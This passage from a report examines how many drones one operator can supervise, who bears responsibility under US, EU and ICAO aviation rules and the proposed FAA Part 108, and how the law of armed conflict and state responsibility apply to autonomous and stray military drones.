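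On 1 December 2026 Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior acquisition officer, warned that "we risk drowning people in the data once we get it all connected". He wanted engineers to simplify the pilot's decisions, just as a phone's touchscreen hides its complicated electronics.

Some invented numbers show how hard that could be. Suppose flying and fighting leave the pilot 40% of their attention for the UAVs, and each interaction takes 30 seconds. With three UAVs, each would operate alone for three and a quarter minutes between interactions. With eight, that rises to nine and a half minutes, which is a long time in air combat. If better software cut each interaction to five seconds, the eight UAVs would operate alone for only about a minute and a half, but the pilot would have five seconds to understand each UAV's situation and make a decision.

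More UAVs also produce more alerts, including false ones. The hypothetical alert system from the earlier section gave one false alert every ten hours per aircraft. With eight aircraft, the pilot would get one every 75 minutes, possibly in the middle of a fight.

### Does each extra aircraft mean less control?

Each extra aircraft leaves an operator less attention for the others. With five aircraft, an operator can give each one an average of 12 minutes per hour. But more attention does not guarantee more control. At Grand Forks in 2021, two pilots and an instructor lost the one Global Hawk they were handling because they misunderstood what it would do next. Having very little to do can also reduce situation awareness, so an operator with one undemanding aircraft might pay more attention after receiving a second.

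An operator supervising five aircraft has no time to choose headings, but can still set goals and limits, such as which field to survey, which town to avoid and when to return. Limits work particularly well for large groups because a planner can load the same geofence into five aircraft or 50, and it takes effect whether or not anyone is watching.

Goals are harder to control because they can change during the flight. The eight wrong strikes in the MIT experiment were failures of control over goals. The aircraft flew well and hit what they aimed at, but the participants had not acted on a change in their orders. The operator therefore keeps control over goals only if they have attention free when a goal changes.

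An organisation should therefore choose the number of aircraft for the busiest moment of the flight, not for an average one. With the numbers from the first example, an operator supervising three aircraft has 60 free seconds in every 150. An operator supervising five has no free time, so one unexpected problem delays help for every other aircraft.

Two of the MIT participants responded differently when they ran out of attention. One concentrated on some of the aircraft and left another circling for more than seven minutes, which made it miss three targets, but the rest of the mission went fairly well. The other tried to keep control of all four aircraft and missed six targets, left one aircraft circling for almost five minutes and sent one through a threat area. That participant did better after giving up and sending aircraft home. Cummings and Mitchell concluded that overloaded people do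 better if they concentrate on fewer aircraft for a while.

An operator can safely leave an aircraft unattended for a while only if it has something safe to do. The simulated UAVs could circle until the operator returned to them, but a real one will run out of fuel. Its lost-link plan will not start, because the link is still working. Planners could add a timer that sends an aircraft home if nobody answers its request within, say, five minutes. They would have to coordinate the timers across the group, since five neglected aircraft could otherwise reach the same runway together, all needing the same busy operator's attention.

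## Who is responsible for safe flight under aviation rules

A UAV that crashes may have been following a route that one person wrote, another approved and a third was supervising along with four other aircraft. Aviation regulators therefore assign responsibility for a flight before take-off. Some rules give it to one named person, usually the pilot in command, while others give most of it to the operating organisation. Airline rules have long combined the two approaches, since the airline and its pilots each need the regulator's approval.

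These rules determine who must keep a flight safe and whose permission to fly the regulator can take away. Courts and insurers, not these rules, decide who pays for any damage.

### One remote pilot, one aircraft

The FAA's *Part 107* (2019) contains the US rules for most civilian UAVs under 55 pounds (25 kilograms). Every flight needs a remote pilot in command with an FAA certificate. Rupprecht Law, a US law firm, explains that this person is directly responsible for the flight and has final authority over it, like the pilot in command of a crewed aircraft. Someone else may handle the controls under certain conditions, but the remote pilot in command remains responsible.

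Before take-off, the pilot must check that the aircraft is safe to fly, that its control link works and that nothing around the site makes the flight dangerous. The pilot must also ensure that the aircraft would not pose an undue hazard if it went out of control for any reason, so the lost-link plan is part of the pilot's legal duty. If the survey quadcopter from the earlier sections loses its link and hits a pylon on its way home, the fact that the ground-station software set the return height does not excuse the pilot.

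Part 107 also requires the pilot to be able to direct the aircraft, but not to fly it by hand. *§ 107.3 Definitions* in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, defines a control station as an interface for controlling the aircraft's flight path. FAA guidance allows automatic flight along a stored route if the pilot can change the route or altitude, or order an immediate landing, so a pilot who only sends new waypoints can comply.

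In an emergency that needs immediate action, the pilot may break any Part 107 rule as far as necessary, but must explain the decision in writing if the FAA asks.

Under the FAA's Part 107, nobody may act as remote pilot in command of more than one aircraft at a time without a waiver. This keeps the pilot's responsibility close to what one person can supervise. The FAA grants waivers, including for light shows in which one pilot is responsible for hundreds of aircraft. That pilot can stop the show but cannot watch each aircraft, so even under Part 107, a person is sometimes responsible for flights that depend mainly on software and preparation.

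### Final responsibility for someone else's plan

The RQ-4 manual similarly makes the pilot in command, also called the aircraft commander, responsible for mission planning. Air Combat Command allows units to use planning teams, so the pilot may have written none of the mission file. The pilot remains responsible even after unit leadership gives approval, and must also ensure that the flight follows command guidance.

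The pilot directs the crew's preparation, which must include checking the software versions, the link frequencies and the choice of mission plan. Pilots must also ensure that the crew uses the best available route and altitudes for collecting images and avoiding threats, which takes far more judgement. The manual therefore lets crews change parts of the mission on the day, or even in flight, if the changes do not compromise safety.

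The manual requires crews to complete enough planning to fly the mission safely, including a thorough study of the contingency routes, and warns that failure to do so is an offence under the Uniform Code of Military Justice. One other paragraph, on the manuals that training units write, carries the same warning. The paragraph under which unit leadership approves mission plans does not, although a careless officer could still face discipline under other rules.

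A crew could therefore commit an offence by failing to study a contingency route, but the manual sets no specific penalty for approving a bad one. This may be because the crew is the last group able to stop the flight. The arrangement is still uneven, since the approvers may have had weeks to examine a file that the crew has to study in a few hours.

### The power to refuse

The pilot with final responsibility for a flight needs the power to refuse it, because a pilot who must fly every mission a commander orders can do little to keep it safe. Part 107 gives the remote pilot this power through final authority, and forbids the pilot to fly an aircraft that is not in a safe condition. The RQ-4's pilot in command can delay a mission, and no commander may then give it to another pilot under the same conditions.

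Some invented numbers show why that last restriction matters. Suppose a squadron has ten available pilots, each of whom would refuse a particular unsafe flight with a probability of 80%, independently of the others. If the commander may ask only one pilot, the flight goes ahead 20% of the time. If the commander may keep asking, the probability of finding a willing pilot is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 89%

The flight would therefore leave with the least cautious pilot nine times out of ten, even though most of the squadron thought it unsafe. Part 107 has no equivalent restriction. If a survey company's pilot refuses to fly in a strong wind, the company can offer the job to another certificated pilot that afternoon, even if the wind has not dropped.

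Under this restriction, one overcautious pilot can hold up a mission that nine others would fly safely. Air Combat Command accepts this for aircraft that are expensive and fly few missions, but a delivery company with thousands of short flights a day might not.

Some rules spare the pilot from having to refuse a mission. If an RQ-4 mission requires dedicated planning and the crew cannot get the four-hour minimum set by the manual, the mission must be cancelled or cut short unless someone with the authority to do so waives the requirement. The pilot does not have to argue that the time is necessary.

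After takeoff, the pilot can no longer refuse the flight but may depart from the rules in some cases. An RQ-4 pilot may deviate from the manual without a waiver when safety requires immediate action in a situation the manual does not cover, and must report the deviation. The emergency power in Part 107 is broader because it also applies to situations the rules cover.

All of these powers depend on the pilot recognising the danger. The crew at Edwards in 1999 could have refused to taxi at 155 knots, but did not know that the mission file contained that speed.

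### A company in place of a pilot

On 7 August 2025, the FAA (2025) proposed a different arrangement, called Part 108, for routine flights beyond visual line of sight, in which nobody on the ground can see the aircraft. Companies currently need individual waivers or exemptions for most of these flights. By late January 2026, the proposal had received just over a million comments.

The final rule may differ from the proposal. The FAA sent the final version to the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs on 10 July 2026, but its contents were not public, according to *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* (Harrison, 2026). The FAA missed Congress's deadline of 7 December 2026, and the rule was still under review the next morning, according to *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026).

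Under the proposal, the operating organisation, which the FAA calls the "operator", would need approval for the area where it plans to fly. The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* describes two kinds of authorisation. Permits would cover lower-risk flights, with limits on the size and number of aircraft. Certificates would cover higher-risk flights, including those with larger aircraft or bigger fleets, and would involve a closer FAA review. All flights would stay at or below 400 feet, and some aircraft could weigh up to 1,320 pounds (about 600 kilograms).

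The organisation would appoint an operations supervisor responsible for overall safety and security, compliance with the rules and staff training. A flight coordinator would oversee the aircraft directly and intervene if necessary. Neither would need a pilot certificate. The Transportation Security Administration would check their backgrounds, in some cases with fingerprints, but the organisation would judge whether they were competent.

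Not every flight would need both an operations supervisor and a flight coordinator. The FAA's summary lists the two positions as requirements for certificate holders. Pilot Institute, a training company, describes them as general requirements that also apply to permit holders, with an exception for recreational flights. A hobbyist would not need an operations supervisor but would still have to stay within ten nautical miles of a flight coordinator, a role the hobbyist would often fill in practice.

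The FAA proposes dropping the pilot certificate because it expects the aircraft to need very little piloting. In the proposal's preamble, quoted by DroneXL (2025), the agency argues that certification would not be "consistent with the envisioned UAS" (unmanned aircraft systems). In another passage, quoted by Pilot Institute, it says that "the role of the pilot has and will continue to decrease" as UAVs become more autonomous.

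| | Part 107 | RQ-4 manual | Proposed Part 108 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has final authority | Remote pilot in command | Pilot in command | Operations supervisor |
| What the authority covers | One aircraft, unless the FAA grants a waiver | One aircraft, until the next handover | All the organisation's aircraft |
| Who supervises the flight | Remote pilot in command | Pilot in command | Flight coordinator |
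| Who judges that person's competence | The FAA | The Air Force | The operating organisation |

Part 108 would therefore still make an individual responsible. Pilot Institute quotes wording that makes the supervisor "directly responsible for and the final authority" over the safety of all the organisation's unmanned aircraft. Part 107 uses almost the same language for a remote pilot. But the supervisor has authority over a fleet and does not direct the aircraft.

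A delivery permit would allow up to 100 aircraft. If each made 20 flights a day, the supervisor would be responsible for 2,000 flights a day. Operations staff could work no more than 14 hours a day, so the supervisor would have about 25 seconds per flight, even with no other duties. Staff could also work no more than 50 hours a week, so if the company flew around the clock, one supervisor would be off duty for at least 118 of the week's 168 hours. The supervisor can therefore be responsible for the company's procedures, but cannot realistically decide whether each aircraft should take off.

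The flight coordinator is closer to what this report calls the operator. Coordinators would need five hours of supervised experience with the aircraft's make and model, and another five hours every 12 months to stay current. They could supervise several aircraft, but the FAA would consider such proposals case by case. In its summary, the FAA gives coordinators the task of intervening during a flight but does not mention a right to refuse one.

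### What the manufacturer and others would have to do

Part 108 would give manufacturers much of the responsibility for deciding what the flight coordinator can do. Under a principle called simplified user interaction, the aircraft's automation handles most of the flying, and the coordinator has limited controls. If the manufacturer provides commands to hold, return and land but not to change altitude, a coordinator who sees a helicopter approaching cannot make the UAV climb or descend out of its way.

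Manufacturers would test each design against industry standards that the FAA accepts and then declare that it complies, without needing a traditional airworthiness certificate for the design. They would also have to inspect and test each aircraft and give the FAA access to their facilities and data.

The manufacturer's manual would set operating limits, including the number of aircraft per flight coordinator. The manufacturer knows the automation well, but a ratio that suits open farmland may be too high for a busy suburb. The manufacturer also sells more aircraft if each customer needs fewer staff. An operating organisation would therefore have good reason to treat the published ratio as a maximum.

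Other companies, called automated data service providers, could help keep UAVs apart from each other and from crewed aircraft. An operating organisation could hire one or provide the service itself. If it hires one, the data used to keep aircraft apart may come from software that neither the organisation nor its flight coordinator can inspect.

At present, UAVs must give way to crewed aircraft. Under the proposal, a crewed aircraft that did not broadcast its position would sometimes have to give way to a Part 108 UAV (Ryan, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, 2026). The exceptions include flights to and from airports, busy controlled airspace and the most densely populated areas. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association objected, and wants UAVs flying beyond visual line of sight to detect and avoid all aircraft, including those that broadcast nothing. A small UAV is very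 hard to see from a moving aeroplane, so the pilot might have a duty to avoid a collision when only the UAV operator's equipment could detect the danger in time.

The operating organisation would have to record each flight's time, purpose, route and altitudes, and the names of the staff assigned to it. It would also keep records of training, maintenance and mechanical problems. Manufacturers would keep test results and a history of each design's configuration, and data service providers would record their software revisions.

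The organisation would report flight totals to the FAA every month. It would also report events such as unplanned landings, lost communications and data service failures. Part 107 already requires a report if a flight causes a serious injury, any loss of consciousness or more than $500 of damage to property other than the aircraft, but not if the aircraft loses its link and causes no harm. Under Part 108, the FAA could notice that one model of aircraft kept losing its link, even if no single company had enough flights to see the pattern.

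### European and international rules

European rules allow flights without a remote pilot under some conditions. EU Regulation 2019/947, which has applied since the end of 2020, defines an autonomous operation as one in which the remote pilot cannot intervene. An aircraft that follows a mission file while someone can still change its course is automatic but not autonomous. Under guidance from EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, losing the link during an ordinary flight does not make it an autonomous operation.

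The regulation sorts flights by risk into the open, specific and certified categories. Flights in the open category are low-risk and need no prior authorisation, but EASA does not allow autonomous operations in this category. In the specific category, which covers many flights beyond visual line of sight, the operating organisation must write procedures and name a remote pilot for each flight. For an autonomous operation, it must instead ensure that people or systems carry out the necessary tasks in every phase of the flight.

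These tasks include checking the aircraft and its surroundings before the flight, and stopping the flight if it endangers people, property or other aircraft. The EU rules start from the tasks, which a named pilot normally does. An organisation that removes the pilot must show who or what does them instead. Part 108 would start from job titles, which are easier to check but may leave a task that no job covers.

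The European definition of autonomous flight depends on whether the remote pilot can intervene. An operator with working data links to five aircraft may be able to intervene on any of them, yet be too busy with one to notice that another needs help. The flight of that second aircraft is still not legally autonomous, although nobody is supervising it for several minutes.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets standards that countries adopt through their own laws. Its Rules of the Air make the pilot in command responsible for following them, whether or not that person is handling the controls, and give the pilot final authority over the aircraft. Since 2012, they have also required remotely piloted aircraft on international flights to be airworthy and to have a licensed remote pilot and an approved operating organisation. ICAO has concentrated on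 aircraft with a remote pilot and left fully autonomous ones for later.

ICAO's new standards for international flights by remotely piloted aircraft, and for the organisations that run them, apply from 26 November 2026. They form Part IV of Annex 6, which covers aircraft operation. Standards for the remote pilot's licence have applied since November 2022. These standards do not directly govern the RQ-4, because the treaty behind ICAO covers only civil aircraft.

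A Part 108 flight coordinator with no pilot certificate would not meet ICAO's requirement for a licensed remote pilot. This will rarely matter for a parcel delivery at 400 feet in Texas, but it could matter for a UAV inspecting equipment far out at sea. The FAA's *Drone Normalization Strategy Report* (2026) includes a plan to work with ICAO on flights over the high seas.

### The case for a named pilot

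A named pilot has a personal reason to refuse an unsafe flight, because the pilot could lose a certificate and perhaps a career. In a strong wind, the pilot is more likely to want to wait than a manager who has promised 2,000 deliveries by evening and may be worried about the schedule. The pilot also has the latest information about the weather and the aircraft, whereas the company's procedures may be a year old.

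The drone company DroneUp opposes removing the remote pilot from Part 108 on similar grounds. It argues that flight coordinators would not meet the standards of established safety roles, and that aviation depends on "proven roles and clear accountability". If the FAA keeps the coordinator role, DroneUp wants more demanding training for it. DroneXL (2025) published a proposal to require only a remote pilot in command for simple, low-risk flights, with no supervisor or coordinator. This is sensible for a one-person survey business, where the same person is pilot, planner and manager.

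Clear accountability does not give the pilot more knowledge, however. At Grand Forks in 2021, the crew did not know that the aircraft's stored logic had no second go-around, and a stricter penalty for the pilot would not have changed that. Regulators who rely mainly on holding the pilot responsible can also miss the cause of an accident. If they suspend one pilot's certificate but leave an error in the mission file, the next pilot will fly the same faulty route.

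Personal penalties can discourage reporting. A pilot who narrowly avoids a pylon has little reason to tell the agency that issued the pilot's certificate. Aviation regulators have tried to reduce this problem with confidential reporting schemes and protection from some penalties, but a company that collects flight data automatically does not depend on the pilot's willingness to report.

### The case for a responsible organisation

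An operating organisation can fix a hazard for all its flights. Suppose a company flies a delivery route 50 times a day with a stored return height of 30 metres, and a new 40-metre crane stands on the return path. A pilot who spots the crane may prevent a crash on one flight, but the company can raise the return height and make every later flight safer. The company also decides how many aircraft each person supervises, which software they use and how much time they have to study a plan.

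The FAA relies on this reasoning in its 2026 strategy. It expects automation to "reduce reliance on individual decisions and actions", and gives a large role to safety management systems. In such a system, an organisation writes down its safety policy, looks for hazards, chooses ways to reduce them and checks whether those measures work. For example, an airline might discover from its flight data that crews often approach one airport too fast, and change the approach procedure before an accident happens.

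But the proposal would require a safety management system only from certificate holders. A permit holder with 100 delivery aircraft would not need one, even though it would employ no certificated pilots. Each of these flights carries less risk because the aircraft are small and cannot fly over the densest crowds. Across hundreds of thousands of flights a year, though, even a rare error in a stored route would eventually hurt someone or damage property.

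An organisation may also absorb a penalty more easily than a pilot can. It can treat a fine as an ordinary business cost. Withdrawing its permit would ground the whole fleet, and a regulator may hesitate to do that over one reckless flight. Naming an operations supervisor helps because it gives the FAA someone to question, but a supervisor who has 25 seconds per flight will usually answer, truthfully, that someone else made the decision.

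The FAA could address these objections without restoring the pilot certificate for every flight. It could leave companies responsible for software, staffing and plans, and give flight coordinators the same protection as RQ-4 pilots, who can refuse a take-off and whose flight cannot then be passed to a more willing colleague until conditions improve. A refusal would disrupt a company with a large fleet much less than it would an Air Force squadron, because the company could divert that aircraft's deliveries to another route.

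## Who is responsible when a mission uses force or crosses a border

The law of armed conflict governs an attack in which a military UAV hits the wrong building, and general rules on the conduct of states govern a UAV's intrusion into a neighbouring country. Aviation rules assign responsibility for keeping a flight safe, but they do not settle who is responsible in either of these cases.

### Precautions in the planning room

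Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, lists the precautions that armed forces must take. As quoted by Queguiner, it requires "constant care" to spare civilians in all military operations, which would include an unarmed surveillance flight. "Those who plan or decide upon an attack" have further duties. They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, choose weapons and methods that keep harm to civilians as low as possible, and refrain from launching an attack if that harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

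The United States has not ratified the protocol, but the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regards these precautions as customary law, which binds every state.

The crew of a crewed bomber can take some of these precautions on the way to the target, but with mission-level control, people take most of them before take-off. Article 57 applies to whoever picks the coordinates, the warhead and the time of arrival, even if they do so days before the flight and far from the ground station. A planner who chooses between two approach routes, one of which crosses a town, probably does "plan or decide upon" the attack, but a clerk who only types in coordinates that others selected probably does not.

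"Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances. A planner with six hours can check more than one with ten minutes, so the same omission may be lawful in an emergency and unlawful in an attack planned in advance. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), people must keep collecting and analysing information up to the launch and, as far as feasible, during the attack itself. A week-old satellite image may be good enough for planning, but not for launching if a newer one is available.

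### An attack that nobody can call off

Article 57 still applies after planning ends. People must call off or pause an attack when they learn that its target is not military or that the attack would harm civilians excessively. Unlike the planning duties, this duty is not assigned to anyone in particular. In practice it falls on whoever has the authority and means to stop the attack, such as an operator watching a video feed or a commander who receives a late report.

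Many attack UAVs have no data link after launch, or lose it on the way. Nobody breaks the law by failing to send a cancellation command that could not have reached the aircraft. But planners cannot avoid the duty to cancel simply by choosing an aircraft without a link, because the law also requires precautions in the choice of weapon. If they could have used a weapon that allows late cancellation, they need a good reason for not doing so.

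Some invented numbers show what is at stake. Suppose that civilians move into a building beside the target, on average, once every 50 hours. The chance that this happens during an uninterrupted period of t hours is

1 − e^(−t ÷ 50)

An attack UAV that flies 600 kilometres at 180 kilometres per hour takes three hours and 20 minutes, so the chance is 6.4%. If the planners launch it from 30 kilometres away, the flight takes ten minutes and the chance falls to 0.3%. If they keep the long flight but can recall the aircraft until two minutes before impact, only those last two minutes matter, and the chance is less than 0.1%, assuming that someone is watching the building and reacts at once.

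The ICRC treats the continuing duty to cancel an attack as evidence that advance instructions alone are not a sufficient precaution. This argument is persuasive when people could have kept a link to the aircraft, but it is harder to apply to a long flight through heavy jamming, where advance instructions may be all that anyone can give. Planners can still narrow those instructions, for example by storing a latest time of attack, after which the aircraft must fly to a safe place and crash.

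Choosing the lost-link route for an armed aircraft is a decision about the use of force. If planners set the aircraft to continue its mission, the attack goes ahead when nobody can stop it. If they set it to return, an enemy can stop the attack by jamming the link. A commander will often prefer the first setting for good military reasons, but it makes the planners' final check before take-off the last one before the attack.

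### Three missions

The contents of the mission file determine how much of an attack people decide in advance. In a coordinate strike, they choose a fixed position. In an area search, they set boundaries and list the types of object the aircraft may attack. In a reassigning group, several aircraft share a list of targets and divide it among themselves during the flight.

| Mission | What the planner knew | What people left to the machine |
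|---|---|---|
| Coordinate strike | The target, its surroundings at the last check, and the approximate time of impact | Navigation, steering and the fuse |
| Area search | The area, the time limit and a description of the permitted targets | Which object to strike, where and when |
| Reassigning group | The list of targets and the aircraft taking part | Which aircraft strikes which target, in what order and from which direction |

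A coordinate strike is the easiest to judge, because the planner can look up what stands at the position, ask who uses it and estimate the blast. The aircraft does not select the target, so the ICRC does not count it as an autonomous weapon, even if it navigates autonomously. The ICRC reserves that term for systems that select and attack targets without human intervention. A coordinate strike can still go badly wrong, because the aircraft will fly to a mistyped position or to a former barracks that is now a school.

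In an area search, the planner approves a description of a target rather than a specific object. After activation, the aircraft attacks whatever its sensors match to that description. Lawyers disagree about when such an attack begins. The ICRC holds that it begins at activation, because that is the last time a person can assess it. On this view, the user must be satisfied that any strike would be lawful, anywhere in the area and at any time while the weapon is active.

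That test is demanding, and whether anyone can meet it depends largely on how the target is described. The ICRC compares a weapon that recognises a type of enemy submarine with one that searches for utility trucks used by soldiers. A merchant ship is unlikely to match the submarine's signature, but fleeing civilians may drive the same trucks. A tank is also a military objective wherever it is, whereas a civilian lorry carrying troops is one only while it carries them.

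Area and time matter as well. Suppose that the software wrongly matches one civilian vehicle in 1,000, and that it examines 500 of them during a search. The chance of at least one wrong match is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ = 39%

If planners cut both the area and the duration to a quarter, and the number of vehicles falls in proportion, the software examines about 31 vehicles. The chance is then 3%, although the software is no more accurate. A planner can therefore reduce the risk without understanding how the software recognises a vehicle, but this does not by itself make the smaller search lawful.

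### Targets that move between aircraft

InternetUA's *ШІ вперше керував бойовими дронами у системі рою* (2026), which repeats the account of the American company Shield AI, describes a test in Oklahoma of two types of aircraft running the company's Hivemind software. A V-BAT, which can circle for hours, relayed data between the ground station and fast Hornet attack UAVs. People loaded only a general mission plan before take-off. During the flight, the software recalculated routes and reassigned targets among the aircraft without human intervention. This was a developer's demonstration, so it is weak evidence of how the software would behave in combat.

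If the group may attack only targets that people have listed, those people choose the targets, but the group still selects the means of attack, which Article 57 also covers. Suppose a planner assigns a small warhead to a target beside a clinic and a large one to an isolated depot. If the aircraft with the small warhead fails and the software sends the large one to the target beside the clinic, the target is still lawful, but the expected damage is no longer what the planner assessed.

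There are 8! = 40,320 ways to assign eight aircraft to eight targets, one each, which is too many for anyone to review. A planner can instead check the 8 × 8 = 64 possible pairings of an aircraft with a target and forbid the dangerous ones. The time and direction of each attack would also need limits.

Cancellation is also more complicated. If an operator tells aircraft C to leave target 5 alone, the software may treat the target as unassigned and give it to aircraft D. The operator has to cancel the target for the whole group, and every aircraft has to receive the change. An aircraft that is out of contact keeps the old list. Engineers could require each aircraft to confirm the list in, say, the two minutes before it attacks, and to break off if it cannot, but jamming would then prevent some attacks.

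The ICRC is sceptical of complex swarms, whose members can together behave in ways that nobody programmed into any one of them. It concludes that swarms based on machine learning would probably be indiscriminate by nature, and so unlawful in any circumstances. That conclusion seems too broad for a group with a closed target list and fixed pairings, because a planner can write down every strike it could make. The conclusion is much stronger for a group that can add targets or change its behaviour as it learns.

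### Intent, knowledge and command

An unlawful strike is not automatically a war crime. The Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court (ICC), normally requires intent and knowledge. A person must mean to cause the result or know that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. ICC judges have generally read such knowledge as near certainty, so awareness of a risk is not enough.

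A planner who enters the coordinates of an apartment block to kill its residents commits a war crime, even if the aircraft does everything else by itself. A planner who honestly believes the block is a barracks normally does not, however careless the mistake. A planner who suspects that the target list is out of date but sends the aircraft anyway might have been guilty at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which accepted recklessness for attacks on civilians, but not at the ICC.

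A case from before the present generation of UAVs shows how responsibility can be assigned when an aircrew is given the wrong target. In May 1999, an American B-2 bomber dropped satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The United States said it had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms procurement agency but had the wrong location for it. A committee that reviewed the bombing campaign for the Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutor concluded that the aircrew should not be held responsible for being given the wrong target. It also considered it inappropriate to hold senior leaders criminally responsible, because officials of another agency had given them false information. The United States dismissed one intelligence officer, reprimanded others and paid compensation, but nobody faced an international trial.

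Under the Rome Statute, military commanders can also be liable for crimes by people under their control if they knew or should have known of the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent them or have them punished. If planners in a squadron deliberately send aircraft to attack hospitals, the commander would not avoid responsibility just because someone else wrote the mission files.

Command responsibility is hard to apply to software because it requires a crime by a subordinate, and an aircraft cannot commit one. If a UAV searching an area kills the passengers of a bus that its software misidentified as a troop carrier, there may be no guilty subordinate whose crime the commander can answer for. Some philosophers call this a responsibility gap. The commander may still be convicted on the basis of what they knew. A commander who keeps launching the UAV along a bus route after several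 reports that its software attacks buses can hardly claim that the next strike was unexpected.

It is less clear how a court would treat a known error rate. Suppose one flight in 20 hits civilians by mistake. A planner who writes the mission file for one flight knows of a 5% risk, but a commander who orders 100 flights is practically certain that at least one will hit civilians, since the chance is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99%. The Rome Statute does not settle whether judges should consider the flights one by one or together.

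### The state that sent the aircraft

State responsibility avoids much of this difficulty. In 2001 the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of lawyers, adopted rules that treat the conduct of a state's armed forces as the conduct of the state, even when they exceed their orders. The rules set no general requirement of intent, and it does not matter which planner, approver or operator made the mistake. Additional Protocol I contains a similar rule for armed conflict and adds a duty to pay compensation where the case demands it.

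The Chicago Convention of 1944 forbids military and other state aircraft from flying over another country without its permission. A state whose UAV crosses a border without permission has therefore normally broken its obligations, even if the crossing was an accident. It must stop the violation and make reparation, which can mean payment, an apology or both.

The state may have an excuse, such as *force majeure* or distress. *Force majeure* covers an irresistible force or unforeseen event that makes it materially impossible to comply, such as a storm that blows an aircraft off course. The excuse fails if the state caused the situation or accepted the risk of it. Distress covers people who break a rule to save lives, and a pilot with a failing engine may rely on it to land abroad. It is of little use when the aircraft is a UAV, because nobody is on board.

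Jamming is the likeliest explanation for a stray UAV in a war, but it is rarely a convincing excuse, because planners know that it will happen. Suppose that an aircraft loses satellite navigation and continues on its compass with an error of 2 degrees. After 300 kilometres it is

300 × tan 2° = 10.5 kilometres

to one side of its route. A crosswind of 10 metres per second that the autopilot cannot detect adds 18 kilometres in half an hour. If planners draw a route 5 kilometres from a border and expect jamming, they have accepted a substantial chance of crossing it. They could choose a route farther away, or store a command to crash if navigation fails.

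### Poland, Romania and Finland

On the night of 9 to 10 September 2025, Russian UAVs entered Poland during a large attack on Ukraine. Prime Minister Donald Tusk told parliament that Poland had recorded 19 violations of its airspace. Polish and allied aircraft shot down some of the UAVs, and Poland called for consultations under Article 4 of the NATO treaty, which any member can request when it feels threatened.

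Russia's Defence Ministry said it had planned no targets on Polish territory and offered to talk to its Polish counterpart. Belarus, which some of the aircraft had crossed, said UAVs had gone off course because of electronic warfare. Poland denied that the incursion was an accident, and Foreign Minister Radosław Sikorski argued that one or two aircraft might have malfunctioned, but not 19.

Sikorski's argument is strong if the aircraft failed independently. Ukraine counted just over 400 UAVs that night. If each had a 0.5% chance of straying into Poland, two would be expected to do so, and the chance of 19 or more would be far below one in a billion. But a single jammer, software fault or badly drawn route could send 19 UAVs off course together. The count therefore rules out separate malfunctions, but is consistent with either a deliberate order or a shared error. Investigators would need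 the stored routes from the wreckage to tell which it was.

Whether the intrusion was a deliberate attack matters a great deal for how Poland may respond, since such an attack could justify force in self-defence. It matters much less for whether Russia was responsible for the intrusion. Russia responded to the accusation of an attack by saying it had no targets in Poland. Even if that is true, the aircraft were in Polish airspace without permission.

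On 13 September, Romanian fighters followed a UAV that had entered Romania during a Russian attack on Ukrainian infrastructure near the Danube. Romania summoned the Russian ambassador. The Russian embassy called the accusation unfounded and suggested that Ukraine had staged a provocation. Unlike Russia's defence over Poland, this one disputed whose aircraft it was, which matters because a state is responsible only for aircraft sent by its own forces or by others acting for it.

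Ukraine's river ports face Romania across the Danube, so an aircraft sent to attack them has very little room for error. If planners attack such targets with UAVs that drift by several kilometres, some border crossings are predictable, and the attacking state can hardly call each one unforeseen.

Stray aircraft can also come from a friendly country. In late March 2026, Ukrainian attack UAVs reportedly came down in south-eastern Finland while Ukraine was striking Russian ports on the Baltic. Ukraine said it had not directed any aircraft at Finland, blamed Russian electronic warfare and apologised. Belarus gave a similar explanation for the UAVs over Poland, but Ukraine accepted that the aircraft were its own. An apology is a recognised form of reparation. If a UAV had destroyed a house, Finland could also have asked for compensation, and Russian jamming would not have been a good reason for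 Ukraine to refuse.

Governments sometimes agree on whose aircraft it was but not on whether it crossed a border. On 20 June 2019, Iran shot down a US Navy version of the Global Hawk near the Strait of Hormuz. The United States said the aircraft had flown no closer than 34 kilometres to the Iranian coast. Iran said it was in Iranian airspace, which extends 12 nautical miles (22 kilometres) from the coast. At 350 knots, an aircraft covers the 12-kilometre difference in just over a minute. Frequent and accurate position reports therefore protect the state that sent the aircraft as well as the operator, although the other government may not believe them.

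### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The main American policy on armed autonomy is the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (January 2023 version). It requires that weapons with autonomous functions let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each shot. Because it does not define "appropriate", the Pentagon can treat an anti-missile gun differently from an aircraft that hunts for vehicles, but violations are also hard to identify.

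The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A particular formation of tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. An autonomous weapon can select targets itself after activation. A weapon that searches an area for permitted types of target is therefore autonomous, even if a person wrote the list of types. A weapon sent to strike set coordinates is semi-autonomous. A group of UAVs that reassigns targets among its members from a closed list would probably be semi-autonomous too, as long as an operator had selected every target on the list.

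Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the armed forces start to use them. Exceptions include supervised systems that defend bases and vehicles against incoming missiles. In urgent cases, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review. Reviewers must verify, among other things, that the weapon finishes its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or request further input from an operator. An aircraft without a link cannot request input, so stopping is the only option left, though the directive does not specify this.

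The directive does not cover unarmed aircraft such as the RQ-4, even when other people use the aircraft's images to choose targets. Everyone who authorises, directs or operates a weapon that the directive covers must use appropriate care and follow the law of war. This can include a planner who directs the weapon's use but never touches the controls.

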